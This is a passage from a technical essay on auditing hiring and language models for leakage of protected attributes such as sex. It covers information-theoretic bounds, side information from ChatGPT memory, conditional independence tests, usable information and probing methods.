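*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) applies this reasoning to a model's inputs. In its example, Alice is an employer who hires with a secret algorithm. The law forbids her to use the protected attribute S, and she claims to use only the applicants' other attributes, X. Bob has to check for discrimination without seeing the algorithm, so he tries to predict S from X. If even the best predictor does poorly, no algorithm that uses only X can treat the groups very differently. The best predictor gives Bob an absolute bound on how well S can be predicted from X, and the data processing inequality extends that bound to every decision Alice could make from X.

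They connect Bob's test to the 80% rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. In their version of the rule, a selection process has disparate impact if the protected group's selection rate is at most 80% of the other group's. Let β be the share of the protected group that Alice selects. If she breaks the rule, she selects at least 1.25β of the other group, so the gap is at least β/4. Bob could then use her decisions as guesses about S, and their balanced error would be

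(1 − gap)/2 ≤ ½ − β/8

So if the lowest balanced error that anyone can achieve from the attributes is above ½ − β/8, Alice can't have broken the rule.

The test is very hard to pass when Alice selects few people. If she selects 40% of the protected group, Bob needs to show that nobody can predict S with a balanced accuracy of 55% or more. For groups of equal size, mutual information below 0.005 nats would be enough. If she selects 2%, the limit on balanced accuracy is 50.25%, and the same formula gives a threshold of 0.0000125 nats.

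Feldman and colleagues note that the threshold becomes vacuous as β approaches zero. They add that a company could exploit this by interviewing many applicants from the protected group without hiring them, which lowers β. Because the threshold depends on β, a certificate that uses last year's β does not cover a stricter hiring rule this year.

Failing the test doesn't show that Alice discriminates, or even that a decision rule based on those attributes could break the 80% rule. Suppose she selects 2% of the protected group, and the only attribute is a yes-or-no feature that matches S 51% of the time in both groups. The feature fails the test because Bob can use it to reach a balanced accuracy of 51%, above the limit of 50.25%. But no decision rule based on that feature can make the ratio of selection rates lower than 0.49/0.51, or about 0.96.

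An auditor who wants a limit on the ratio at every selection rate can use another result by McNamara and colleagues. Let η be the highest probability of S = 1 that any value of Z gives. The rate of positive decisions for S = 0, divided by the rate for S = 1, can then be as low as

P(S=1)(1 − η) / (P(S=0) η)

but no lower. In the 82% example, the lowest ratio is 0.18/0.82, or about 0.22. For every possible decision rule to pass the 80% test with equal groups, no representation may make either sex more than about 55.6% likely. This is much stricter than a limit on the gap because it depends on the single most revealing representation. If one CV in a million gave away the applicant's sex, an employer could select only that applicant, and the ratio would be zero.

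Feldman and colleagues tried their certificate on three datasets: 118 firefighters' promotion exam results, 1,000 German credit records and 48,842 US income records. They made 21 versions of each, altering the attributes to different degrees to hide S, and trained three types of classifier. When the test certified a dataset, the classifiers almost always satisfied the 80% rule. The few exceptions were very close to the threshold, and the researchers attributed them to error in the measured β. Such errors arise whenever an auditor has to estimate these quantities from data, and they need separate treatment.

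### When the representation reveals as much as the input

An absolute bound on Z is tighter than one on X only if the model loses information about S. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that standard language models almost surely lose none, because they map different texts to different vectors at the last position.

Their theorem covers decoder-only transformers (which read text from left to right) with a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length. It holds if the starting weights come from a continuous distribution and training takes a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1. Every component must also be real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it around each point. The researchers checked the activation functions in 18 models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and found that all the functions are real-analytic.

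For two different CVs, the squared distance between their vectors is a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one choice of weights for which the vectors differ, so the distance is not zero everywhere, and random starting weights have probability zero of making the vectors coincide. They then show that a gradient step cannot map a region of weights that has volume into a set that has none, so training almost surely never brings the vectors together. The theorem covers gradient descent on the full dataset or on small batches, but as stated it doesn't cover Adam, the update rule developers usually use to train language models.

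Collision tests on six models suggest that the result holds in practice anyway. For each model, the researchers compared the vectors of 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, other web pages and computer code, about 5 billion pairs in all. No two vectors coincided. The smallest distance in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001, a thousand times their threshold for a collision. In a harsher test, they took the ten texts with the closest vectors, added every item in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. They again found no collisions.

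The theorem does not hold if two words have identical starting vectors, because CVs that differ only in those words then give the same representation. Components that are not real-analytic can also merge texts, as can quantisation, which rounds a model's numbers to save memory. When the researchers rounded the weights of several models to 4 or 8 bits, they still found no collisions. But they did not round the representations, and an auditor who stored each number in Z to one decimal place could merge CVs whose original representations differed.

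In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) also reconstructed short prompts from GPT-2's last-layer vectors at all positions. With their most thorough settings, they recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts exactly.

If different CVs always give different vectors, then Z is a one-to-one function of X. As shown earlier, any measure that obeys the inequality then has the same value for X and Z, whether it is mutual information, total variation or maximal correlation. The same is true at every layer, because the layers up to that point form a smaller transformer that meets the same conditions.

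The measure therefore can't rank layers or models by leakage. An auditor who computed it exactly for layer 5 and layer 20, or for two different models that read the same CVs, would get the same number, and that number would describe the CVs. Probes give different scores for different layers because their scores also depend on how easy the information is to extract.

Removing bias from a model may not change the measure either. Karvonen and Marks reduced differences in interview rates by neutralising directions that correlated with race and gender. Removing one direction makes two CVs' vectors identical only if they differed only along that direction. If no two CVs differed in this way, the mutual information stays the same, even though the model's decisions have become fairer.

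Equality can also rule out a small absolute bound. Parasurama and Sedoc's classifier, given a man's CV and a woman's, ranked them correctly about 82% of the time. If the total variation distance between the two groups' CVs is d, no classifier can do this more than 1 − (1 − d)²/2 of the time, so d must be at least 0.40. A transformer that maps each of those CVs to a different representation preserves this distance, and some classifier using those representations could produce a gap of at least 40 percentage points between the groups.

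A designer can get a smaller bound only by making the model lose information, either by adding noise or by giving different CVs the same output. Gupta and colleagues add random noise to their representations, which can reduce I(S;Z) below I(S;X). A hiring score with ten possible values gives many CVs the same output, so exact measures of the score can again differ between models.

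## When can a representation hold information that the audited input lacks?

A representation Z holds information about S that the recorded input X lacks when S and Z are still dependent among people with the same X, that is, when I(S;Z|X) > 0. This requires side information, meaning anything that affects Z but is missing from X.

Call the side information M, and suppose the model computes Z from X and M. Applying the data processing inequality to people who share the same input gives

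I(S;Z|X) ≤ I(S;M|X)

Side information adds to leakage only if it depends on the protected attribute S among people with the same input. For example, a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) adds no leakage if it is the same for every applicant.

For the hiring model, harmful side information could arrive in several ways:

- The application system sends the model an email address or upload time along with the CV, but the audit log keeps only the CV.
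- Each branch of the company writes its own system prompt, and the branches attract different groups of applicants.
- The model has a stored memory of earlier conversations with the applicant.
- The model retrieves other documents while it reads the CV, such as the applicant's public profile.
- The company routes applicants to different versions of the model depending on where they live.
- The model reads the whole CV, but the log keeps only the first two pages. The third page mentions a women's engineering society.

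The data processing inequality still applies when the model truncates the input more than the log does. If the model reads two pages and the log keeps three, Z is still a function of X.

An auditor who finds the side information M can add it to the record. The input is then X and M together, and the inequality guarantees I(S;Z) ≤ I(S;X,M). This is a weaker guarantee than I(S;Z) ≤ I(S;X), because X and M together may reveal more about S than X alone.

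### ChatGPT's memory

In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations. The developer Simon Willison described one result in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (2025). He uploaded a photograph of a dog and asked ChatGPT to dress it in a pelican costume. The image included a sign for Half Moon Bay, the Californian town where Willison lives, although his request had not mentioned it.

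When asked about the sign, ChatGPT answered that it suited the setting of the photograph and that Willison had mentioned being in the town before. A model's explanation of its own output is weak evidence, but Willison also got ChatGPT to print the summary of past chats that OpenAI's software was adding to each new conversation. It included the town, the name on the account, the country, the type of phone and the local hour. An auditor who logged only the photograph and the request would have missed all of this, including the account name, which alone would reveal most users' sex.

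Memories can also contain protected attributes directly. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied 2,050 memory entries from a group of 80 ChatGPT users who donated their histories. Using GPT-4o, they found what EU law calls special-category data, which includes health, religion and ethnic origin, in 7% of the entries, and 54% of the users had at least one such entry. These figures are approximate, because GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on average. In 96% of cases, the user had not explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember anything.

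The side information can even be a guess at the protected attribute. OpenAI has rolled out a ChatGPT feature that estimates whether a user is under 18 (Panzer, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, 2026), using signals such as the age of the account and the times of day when the user is active (OpenAI, *Our approach to age prediction*). ChatGPT may apply extra protections to users it predicts are under 18. If those protections change the model's instructions, the representation of an identical prompt will depend on the user's predicted age.

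### Memorised training records

Suppose the hiring model's training data included a religious organisation's membership list, and the model memorised it. An applicant's CV gives their full name but does not mention religion, yet the representation encodes whether they are a member. Whether this information came from outside the input depends on what the auditor treats as random.

For simplicity, assume that everyone has a unique name, that half of all people are members, that membership cannot be guessed from a name alone, and that the model has memorised the whole list. S is membership and X is the name.

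One option is to treat the weights as fixed and draw applicants at random. Z is then a function of X, and the inequality holds. The name identifies one person, who either is or isn't a member, so it carries 1 bit of information about membership. The model acts as a lookup table for the name.

The other option is to treat the weights as random too. Probabilities are then taken over many possible histories, in each of which a coin flip decides each person's membership before the organisation compiles its list and the developer trains the model. Across these histories, a person's name gives no information about their membership, but the weights encode the list, so they are side information.

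| | Fixed weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| I(S;X) | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| I(S;Z) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| I(S;Z\|X) | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Both columns describe the same model and the same vectors. They agree once the auditor conditions on the weights θ, because I(S;Z|θ) ≤ I(S;X|θ) holds in either case, and both sides equal 1 bit here.

Treating the weights as fixed suits an auditor who wants to know whether the deployed system receives anything about applicants apart from their CVs, while treating them as random suits one who wants to know what training on the list added. The second question may matter more to the people on the list, because a recruiter who has never seen it can learn nothing about their religion from their names but could learn it from the representation. A probe trained on other people's names couldn't predict religion from a new name either, so an audit based on probes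 could report more information in the representation than in the name, even though Z depends only on X.

### A breach that the comparison misses

If there is a true excess of I(S;Z) over I(S;X), the representation Z must hold information about S from outside X. But Z can also hold outside information without such an excess, so an auditor who relies on the comparison can miss a breach.

Suppose again that S is a fair coin and X matches it 90% of the time, so I(S;X) is 0.531 bits. This time the model ignores X, and its representation is a separately stored copy of S that is right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to those in X. Stored copies are sometimes wrong in practice. When an Axios reporter asked ChatGPT for a portrait based on its memories, the portrait included a wedding ring, though the reporter was no longer married (*ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you*, 2025).

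I(S;Z) is then 0.278 bits. This is well below 0.531, so the comparison passes, although all of Z's information about S came from outside the input. The conditional quantity reveals the breach:

I(S;Z|X) = H(Z|X) − H(Z|X,S) ≈ 0.827 − 0.722 = 0.105 bits

It is smaller than 0.278 bits because X had already revealed part of what the stored copy reveals.

An auditor who added Z to the input and checked whether a probe became more accurate would also miss this breach. When X and Z disagree, X is more likely to be right, so the best guess always follows X and stays 90% accurate. Only the confidence of the guess changes, rising to about 97% when X and Z agree and falling to about 69% when they disagree. To detect this change, the auditor would need to score the probe's probabilities, for example by logarithmic loss.

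The comparison would fail here only if the stored copy were right more than 90% of the time. The more the input reveals about S, the larger a breach can be without being detected.

If Z keeps the input as well as the stored copy, however, I(S;Z) is about 0.636 bits. This exceeds I(S;X) by 0.105 bits, which equals the conditional information, as it does whenever X can be recovered from Z. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that X can normally be recovered from the last-position vector of a language model that receives the side information as part of the prompt. Comparing the exact values of I(S;Z) and I(S;X) would therefore catch every breach for that vector, but it could still miss one for a hiring score, which discards most of the CV.

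### Testing the condition directly

An auditor can avoid the comparison by testing whether S and Z are independent given X. This is straightforward when many people have the same input. Suppose the application form has only multiple-choice questions, and many applicants submit identical forms. The auditor groups identical forms and measures how strongly Z is related to sex within the groups. The auditor then shuffles the recorded sexes within each group many times, recalculating the measure after each shuffle. If S and Z are independent given X, every shuffle is as likely as the real arrangement, so the real value should be among the top 5% of all the values no more than 5% of the time.

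*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) proves that this local permutation test keeps its false-positive rate at or below the chosen level at any sample size. But if every applicant has a different input, as is almost always the case with CVs, there is nothing to shuffle and the test never detects anything.

No other test can fully solve this problem. Suppose the inputs vary continuously and a test has a false-positive rate of at most 5% for every continuous distribution that satisfies the condition. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2019) proved that the test then has at most a 5% chance of detecting any given violation, however large the sample. This is no better than ignoring the data and reporting a violation at random 5% of the time. The theorem still applies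 when S is binary.

Shah and Peters' proof hides one variable in the distant digits of another. It starts with a distribution in which Z leaks information about S beyond what X contains, then changes X very slightly so that digits far beyond the decimal point encode S. S can now be read from X alone, so Z adds nothing and the condition holds. The test must therefore report no leak at least 95% of the time on the altered data, which are almost identical to the original data. A test might react to the particular digits that changed, but there are many places to hide S, and Shah and Peters show that at least one of them avoids this.

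Angelopoulos and colleagues give a shorter proof. They draw a billion people from the true distribution and treat them as the whole population. No two have the same input, so X determines both S and Z in this population, and the condition holds. A valid test can therefore report a violation in at most 5% of samples from it. They then draw 1,000 people from this population, allowing repeats. The sample is indistinguishable from 1,000 fresh draws from the true distribution unless somebody appears twice, which has a probability of at most 0.05%. So the test's chance of detecting a violation in the true distribution is at most 5.05%, and starting with more than a billion people lowers this limit towards 5%. Like the memorised membership list, this argument works because an input that identifies a person also determines everything else about them.

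Text is not continuous, but this raises the limit only slightly. In a version for discrete inputs, which Angelopoulos and colleagues set as an exercise, the limit is 5% plus the probability that any two people in the sample have the same input.

The theorem covers large violations as well as small ones. Shah and Peters show that some violating distributions have a total variation distance of at least 1/24 from every distribution that satisfies the condition. Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing*, explain the difficulty using a distance that measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. They prove that moving probability an arbitrarily small distance can make any continuous distribution on a bounded range satisfy the condition.

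### Assumptions that restore power

A useful test has to rule out some of these distributions in advance. Shah and Peters's own test, the generalised covariance measure, assumes that regression can predict the variables well enough from the input. For a single number in Z, it works as follows:

1. Predict that number from the CV, and separately predict S from the CV.
2. Subtract each prediction from the true value to get two residuals for every applicant.
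3. Multiply each applicant's two residuals together, average the products and divide by the standard error.

If the condition holds and the product of the two mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of applicants, the result is approximately standard normal. If Z is a vector, the auditor can repeat this for every number in Z and compare the largest result with a higher threshold.

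In the stored-copy example, the expected result for 100 applicants is about 2.9, above the usual threshold of 1.96, so the test would usually detect a violation that the comparison would miss even with unlimited data. But the test only detects violations in which the residuals tend to move together. It would miss one in which sex affected how much a number in Z varied but not its average. If both regressions are poor, information from the CV remains in both residuals and can cause a false alarm.

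Another common assumption is smoothness, which here means that the probability that an applicant is a woman changes only gradually with the input. The auditor can then group applicants with similar inputs and shuffle their sexes within each group. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this raises the false-positive rate by at most Lh√(2n), where n is the number of applicants, h is the width of each group and L measures how quickly the probability changes. Suppose the input is one number between 0 and 1, L is 1 and there are 10,000 applicants. To keep the increase below one percentage point, the auditor would need more than 14,000 groups, and about half of the applicants would be alone in their group.

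*Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Chen, Hore and Barber, 2026) makes this more practical by forming the groups after looking at the inputs. For example, the auditor can sort applicants by input and pair neighbours. The paper gives new limits on the false-positive rate and shows that even groups of two lose at most a constant factor of power when the distributions are smooth.

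Even if we assume smoothness, testing with a continuous input takes a lot of data. Neykov and colleagues show that when S and Z take a few values and X is a single number, the smallest violation that any test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), so halving it takes about 5.7 times as many people. The smoothness assumption is also doubtful for CVs, because changing one first name can move the probability that the applicant is a woman from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

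*Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (Hore, Soloff and colleagues, 2026) replaces the smoothness assumption with one about direction. Suppose the only input is the length of an applicant's career breaks, and that longer breaks never make it less likely that the applicant is a woman. The auditor pairs applicants with shorter and longer breaks, choosing pairs in which Z suggests that the one with the shorter break is the woman. If that turns out to be true unusually often, the auditor concludes that Z contains information about sex that the input lacks. Randomly swapping the sexes within pairs shows how often would be unusual, and the false-positive rate stays within the chosen limit for any sample size. The method can handle several inputs, but the auditor has to know the direction of each one's effect.

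### Running the model again

Shah and Peters point out that conditional independence becomes testable when one of the conditional distributions is known. Auditors with access to the model know one, because they can determine the distribution of the representation Z given any recorded input.

If the model is deterministic, the auditor can rerun it on each recorded CV alone, without memory, metadata or retrieval, and compare the result with the representation from the live system. If they match in every case, Z was a function of X for those applicants, and no statistical test is necessary. A mismatch shows that something else affected Z, though the cause could be harmless, such as different rounding on another computer.

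If the model adds random noise, the auditor can run it 99 times on every CV to create 99 artificial datasets, then measure how strongly Z is related to sex in each of them and in the real dataset. If the live system used only the CV, the real dataset should rank among the top five of the 100 no more than 5% of the time. This requires no assumption about how CVs are related to sex. But the test can also raise an alarm when side information unrelated to sex changes the distribution of Z.

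When the auditor suspects a particular channel, it is simpler to hold the input fixed and vary that channel, for example by submitting one CV many times with different stored memories. This creates the repeated inputs that real data lack. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 announcement of a new memory system, contains a comparison of this kind. ChatGPT answered a request for takeaway food with places in Singapore when its memory of a trip was out of date, and with places near Portola Valley, California, when its memory was current.

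*The Personalization Trap* (2025) did this on a larger scale, testing the emotional understanding of 15 models with and without a user profile in memory. The profiles significantly changed the performance of 11 models, nearly always for the worse, and the effects differed by the user's age and gender.

Such an experiment shows that Z depends on M. How much Z reveals about S also depends on how closely M is related to S among real users, and invented profiles can make that relationship much stronger than it is in practice. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) notes that most earlier studies used artificial conversation histories, and it uses histories written by real users. It also describes an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B was asked to infer users' race from realistic histories and other cues. The model mostly answered "White" unless the user had stated their race. An auditor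 can't conclude from such answers that the representation lacks information about race, since the model may encode information that doesn't appear in its answers.

### Labels as the wrong baseline

*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), a well-known study of image classifiers, seems to show models leaking more information than they received. Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to recognise objects in the COCO collection of photographs and actions in another collection, imSitu. They then trained two sets of attackers, small four-layer networks, to predict whether the person in each image was a man or a woman. One set received the correct labels for the image, such as "plate" or "cooking", and the other received the model's raw scores for the possible labels. Both saw equal numbers of men and women, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

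They repeated the experiment after removing images until each label appeared about equally often with men and women. The table shows how often the attackers were right.

| Dataset | From correct labels | From model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.72% | 70.46% |
| COCO, balanced | 53.15% | 63.22% |
| imSitu, original | 68.26% | 76.93% |
| imSitu, balanced | 53.99% | 74.83% |

The researchers call the excess bias amplification. To measure it fairly, they randomly corrupted the correct labels until the labels were as inaccurate as the model's predictions. The excess was 10.37 percentage points for balanced COCO and 21.63 for balanced imSitu, slightly more than for the original data.

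None of this violates the data processing inequality. The model computes its outputs from the image, so they can hold no more information about gender than the image does. Annotators produced the labels separately, and the labels are not a step between the image and the output. The labels also contain far less detail than the image, since COCO labels only 80 kinds of object and imSitu gives each image one verb. Attackers on the outputs also had the advantage of graded scores, while attackers on the labels received only yes-or-no values.

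Much of the extra information came from the people in the pictures. Blacking out the people in the original imSitu images lowered the attackers' accuracy on the outputs from 76.93% to 63.14%, and in COCO from 70.46% to 64.00%.

The result shows that the outputs contain information about gender that the labels lack. If the outputs reveal more about gender than the labels do, the identity behind the inequality implies that they must still depend on gender among images with the same labels. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model relies on unlabelled features. For example, if children often appear in pictures of cooking, the model may learn to associate children with cooking. Children also appear more often with women than with men, so the model would then predict cooking too often for women, even if the training set showed equal numbers of men and women cooking.

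Changing the representation can help with this problem, which balancing the labels can't fix. Wang and colleagues trained the networks to do their task and to stop another classifier from predicting gender from an internal layer. On the balanced data, the attackers' accuracy fell from 63.22% to 54.91% for COCO and from 74.83% to 57.49% for imSitu. The networks' F1 scores on their own tasks fell by three to four points.

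## Why can a classifier find the attribute more easily in a representation than in the input?

A model can make a protected attribute easier to find without adding any information about it. A probe may then do better on the representation Z than on the input X, even if the model computed Z from X alone. Mutual information doesn't measure this change, because it counts everything an observer with unlimited computing power could extract. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure that counts only what a limited class of predictors can extract. This usable information can increase when a model processes its input, so it violates the data processing inequality.

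### Defining usable information

The definition has three steps:

1. Choose a predictive family V, the set of predictors that the observer may use, such as all linear probes. Each predictor takes an input and returns a probability for every value of S. The family must also let the observer ignore the input and give everyone the same probabilities.
2. Find the lowest average logarithmic loss that any predictor in V can reach when it sees X. This is the conditional entropy within the family, H_V(S|X). Do the same for predictors that see nothing, which gives H_V(S).
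3. Subtract one from the other:

I_V(X→S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with a fixed error variance, usable information equals the variance in S that linear regression on X explains. Usable information is never negative, because the observer can always ignore the input. It is zero when X and S are independent, but it can also be zero when they are dependent.

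Xu and colleagues illustrate the idea with encryption. Suppose X is a message encrypted with RSA, a standard method, using a public key. With unlimited computing power, anyone could work out the original text from X, so both versions have the same mutual information with any label, such as the message's topic. But ordinary language-processing programs can predict almost nothing from the encrypted version and much more from the original. Decryption therefore creates usable information, which violates the data processing inequality. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) accepts this violation because it helps explain why learned representations are useful at all.

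The inequality still sets a ceiling. Most probes can match the overall proportions of S exactly, so H_V(S) equals H(S). A limited predictor can't have a lower loss than the best unlimited one, so

I_V(Z→S) ≤ I(S;Z) ≤ I(S;X)

However much a model increases usable information, the result can't exceed the mutual information that was in the input.

### The exclusive-or of two bits

Let the input X be two independent fair bits, A and B, and let S be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. The two bits together determine S, so I(S;X) is 1 bit.

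A linear probe computes a score c + w₁A + w₂B and converts it into a probability that S = 1. The average score is c + (w₁ + w₂)/2 both over the two pairs with S = 1 and over the two pairs with S = 0. Because the loss is a convex function of the score, spreading the scores around this shared average can only increase the loss. The best linear probe therefore gives everyone a probability of ½. Its loss is 1 bit, the same as for a probe with no input, so the linear usable information is zero.

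Now suppose the model computes the exclusive-or and stores it as Z. A linear probe reads S directly from Z, so usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit while mutual information stays at 1 bit.

A linear rule can still discriminate using the original bits. The rule "accept if at least one bit is 1" accepts everyone with S = 1 and half of those with S = 0, a gap of 50 percentage points. Low mutual information limits such gaps, but zero linear usable information does not, even for linear rules. The probe gains nothing from this rule under logarithmic loss because the rule mispredicts S whenever both bits are 1, and the probe would have to assign high probability to the wrong value there.

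### What the limit buys and what it costs

In exchange for the inequality, the auditor gets a guarantee about estimation. With N people whose S is known, the auditor can find the predictors in V with the lowest loss on that sample and subtract their losses to get an estimate Î_V. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

|I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4R_N + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

The terms are:

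- R_N is the Rademacher complexity of the family, which measures how well it can fit noise. Assign +1 or −1 to each person at random, find the predictor whose log probabilities line up best with those signs, and average the result over many assignments.
- B is the largest size that a predictor's log probability can have. It stops one confident mistake from dominating the average.
- δ sets the chance that the bound fails.

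For many families, R_N shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of people halves the error. Xu and colleagues derive a bound for linear predictors with bounded weights. The number of dimensions does not appear in this bound, but it can still affect the bound through the length of the input vectors. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a representation has a typical size of 1, the vector has a length of about 55.

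The bound can also be loose. Suppose the auditor keeps all probabilities between 1% and 99%, so that B is about 4.6 nats, and wants 95% confidence. With 10,000 people, the last term alone is 0.25 nats, which is over a third of the maximum for a binary attribute. Reducing it to 0.025 nats takes a million people. The theorem also assumes the auditor finds the best predictor on the sample, which training a neural network does not ensure.

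*Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) proves for finite sets that the inequality still holds when predictors are limited, provided the allowed rules are stable under the processing. In an audit, stability means that if a probe is allowed on Z, running the model on X and then applying that probe must count as an allowed probe on X. Some fairness constraints meet this condition automatically, because they restrict only how decisions depend on people's true characteristics, and running the model first does not change that relationship. Linear probes don't meet it when the model is nonlinear, because the model and probe together are no longer linear in X. Van Rooyen leaves limits on computing power to future work.

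An auditor can use this result to restore the inequality by letting the input probe run the model. The comparison then can't show whether the model has made S easier to extract, but a true excess for Z would again be evidence of side information.

### The dispute over probing

Researchers met this problem when they used probes to find out what language models encode about grammar. Many preferred simple probes, arguing that a complex probe might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the representation contains. Pimentel and colleagues rejected this distinction. They treat probing as estimating mutual information, so they prefer the probe with the lowest loss, however complex it is.

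Pimentel and colleagues then used the data processing inequality to question probing itself. If BERT gives different sentences different vectors, its representation contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence, and researchers using a perfect probe would learn about language instead of about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that BERT might make the information easier to extract, but said that ease of extraction was hard to define and left it to later work.

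Their argument implies that an auditor should use the strongest available probe on both the input and the representation. If the model preserves all the information in its input, any measured difference between the two would then come from estimation error or side information.

*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* defines ease of extraction by limiting the data instead of the probe. An agent starts with prior beliefs about how Z relates to S and updates them with N labelled examples. Bayesian mutual information is the amount by which seeing Z then reduces the agent's average loss on new cases. This average is taken over the true distribution rather than the agent's beliefs, so an agent with wrong beliefs can do worse by looking at Z.

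For example, suppose S is a fair coin and Z is an unrelated fair coin, but an agent with no data believes that they match two-thirds of the time. Without Z, the agent's average loss when predicting S is 1 bit. With Z, it is ½ log₂(3/2) + ½ log₂ 3, or about 1.085 bits, so the Bayesian mutual information is about −0.085 bits.

This quantity violates the data processing inequality because processing can change how quickly the agent learns. With unlimited data and under some technical conditions, it converges to the true mutual information if the agent's possible beliefs include the truth, and to usable information if they don't.

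The researchers trained probes to label parts of speech and grammatical relations in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, using anywhere from one example to each language's whole dataset. In the English part-of-speech task, the results for fixed random word vectors slowly approached those for fastText vectors. Both kinds of vector identify the word, so they contain the same information, but the probes needed more examples to use the random ones. When examples of grammatical relations were scarce, BERT and similar models gave negative values because the probes overfitted the models' long vectors.

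An auditor who takes this view would compare learning curves. If an attacker needed 50,000 labelled CVs to predict sex from the text but only 500 to predict it equally well from Z, the curves would show the difference even if they eventually met. An auditor who reported a single figure would need to state how much labelled data the attacker had.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, draw a different conclusion from the inequality. They take the encryption example to show that mutual information is the wrong target for probing, so they measure usable information instead.

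They also object to subtracting a baseline's probe score from the representation's score. Suppose a representation encodes parts of speech only for ambiguous words. Subtraction gives it a lower score than the word alone, since most words are unambiguous, although it contains exactly what the word lacks. Conditional probing trains one probe on the baseline and another on the baseline and the representation together. The difference estimates

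I_V(Z→S|X) = H_V(S|X) − H_V(S|X,Z)

where the baseline here is the input X. In their tests on ELMo, an older language model, subtraction gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information beyond the word vector for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss between layers was information that the word vector already supplied.

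In an audit, conditional probing can detect some breaches that a comparison of totals misses, but it can also give a positive result when there is no breach. The table compares the exclusive-or model with the earlier stored-copy example, in which the input matches S 90% of the time and Z is a separate record of S that is right 80% of the time. All values are exact and in bits, and V is the family of linear probes.

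| Quantity | Exclusive-or, no side information | Stored copy, side information |
|---|---|---|
| I(S;Z) − I(S;X) | 0 | −0.253 |
| I(S;Z\|X) | 0 | 0.105 |
| I_V(Z→S) − I_V(X→S) | 1 | −0.253 |
| I_V(Z→S\|X) | 1 | 0.105 |

Of the four measures, only conditional mutual information is positive exactly when Z contains information about S from outside the input. Conditional usable information is larger for the harmless source than for the breach. If it is positive, an auditor knows that Z helps linear probes but needs other evidence, such as a rerun of the model on the recorded input, to find out why.

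### Certifying against a limited class of attackers

Choosing a predictive family means ignoring attackers outside it. Xu and colleagues tested how much this matters on three datasets common in fairness research, covering income, credit and health. They trained representations to hide a sensitive attribute from one family of attackers, then attacked them with others. The representations usually leaked least to the family they had been trained against. One was trained against a predictor that compares each person with similar people in the training data, but it still leaked the attribute to a small neural network. The network's score for ranking pairs correctly was 0.857, where 0.5 is chance.

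A representation that is safe against linear probes can leak S even through further linear processing. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, call a representation guarded if log-linear predictors (the usual linear probes that output probabilities) have less than some small ε of usable information about S. They ask whether the decisions of a linear classifier trained on a guarded representation can reveal S.

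For a classifier with two possible outputs, they prove that the decisions also stay below ε, but only for a simplified family whose predictors can output just two probabilities, δ and 1 − δ. The result does not hold for ordinary linear probes. In the exclusive-or example, the two bits are perfectly guarded against these probes, yet the decision "at least one bit is 1" contains 0.31 bits of information about S, and a linear probe can use all of it.

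Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a linear classifier with more outputs can leak almost all the information about S, even if the representation itself is guarded. Suppose that S is binary and balanced, and that linear boundaries divide the representation space into K regions, with everyone in a region having the same value of S. Then for any η > 0, there is a linear classifier with K outputs whose chosen label contains more than 1 − η bits of usable information about S.

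Their example has the same structure as the exclusive-or. It places four clusters of people in the four quadrants of a plane and uses a classifier with four outputs, each with weights that point into a different quadrant. Each output scores highest in its own quadrant, so the chosen label identifies the quadrant. A second linear probe can then assign a separate probability of S = 1 to each label. The protection fails because choosing the highest score is a nonlinear step, even though each score is a linear function of the representation.

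They tested the theory on short biographies labelled with gender and profession. They represented each biography by a BERT vector and applied RLACE, a method that removes directions until linear probes can no longer predict gender. Afterwards, linear probes were at most two percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common gender. The researchers then measured leakage in two ways:

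- They trained classifiers to distinguish 15 pairs of professions. The predicted professions leaked little about gender.
- They trained linear classifiers with 2 to 64 outputs to produce whatever labels best revealed gender. With four to eight outputs, the labels recovered almost all of it.

The second test used deliberately adversarial labels that did not stand for professions, so the result does not show that an ordinary profession classifier would leak as much. It does undermine the use of a bound on linear usable information to certify Z for any later use, because that bound may not hold after even one further layer. A bound on mutual information covers whatever a bank or employer computes from Z.

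Ravfogel and colleagues also give a guarantee based on accuracy. If the two groups are equal in size and no linear classifier predicts group membership with accuracy ε or more above chance, then any binary linear classifier's rates of positive decisions for the two groups differ by at most 2ε. The two bits of the exclusive-or would fail this test for a small ε, because the best linear rule is right 75% of the time.

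### Erasing an attribute

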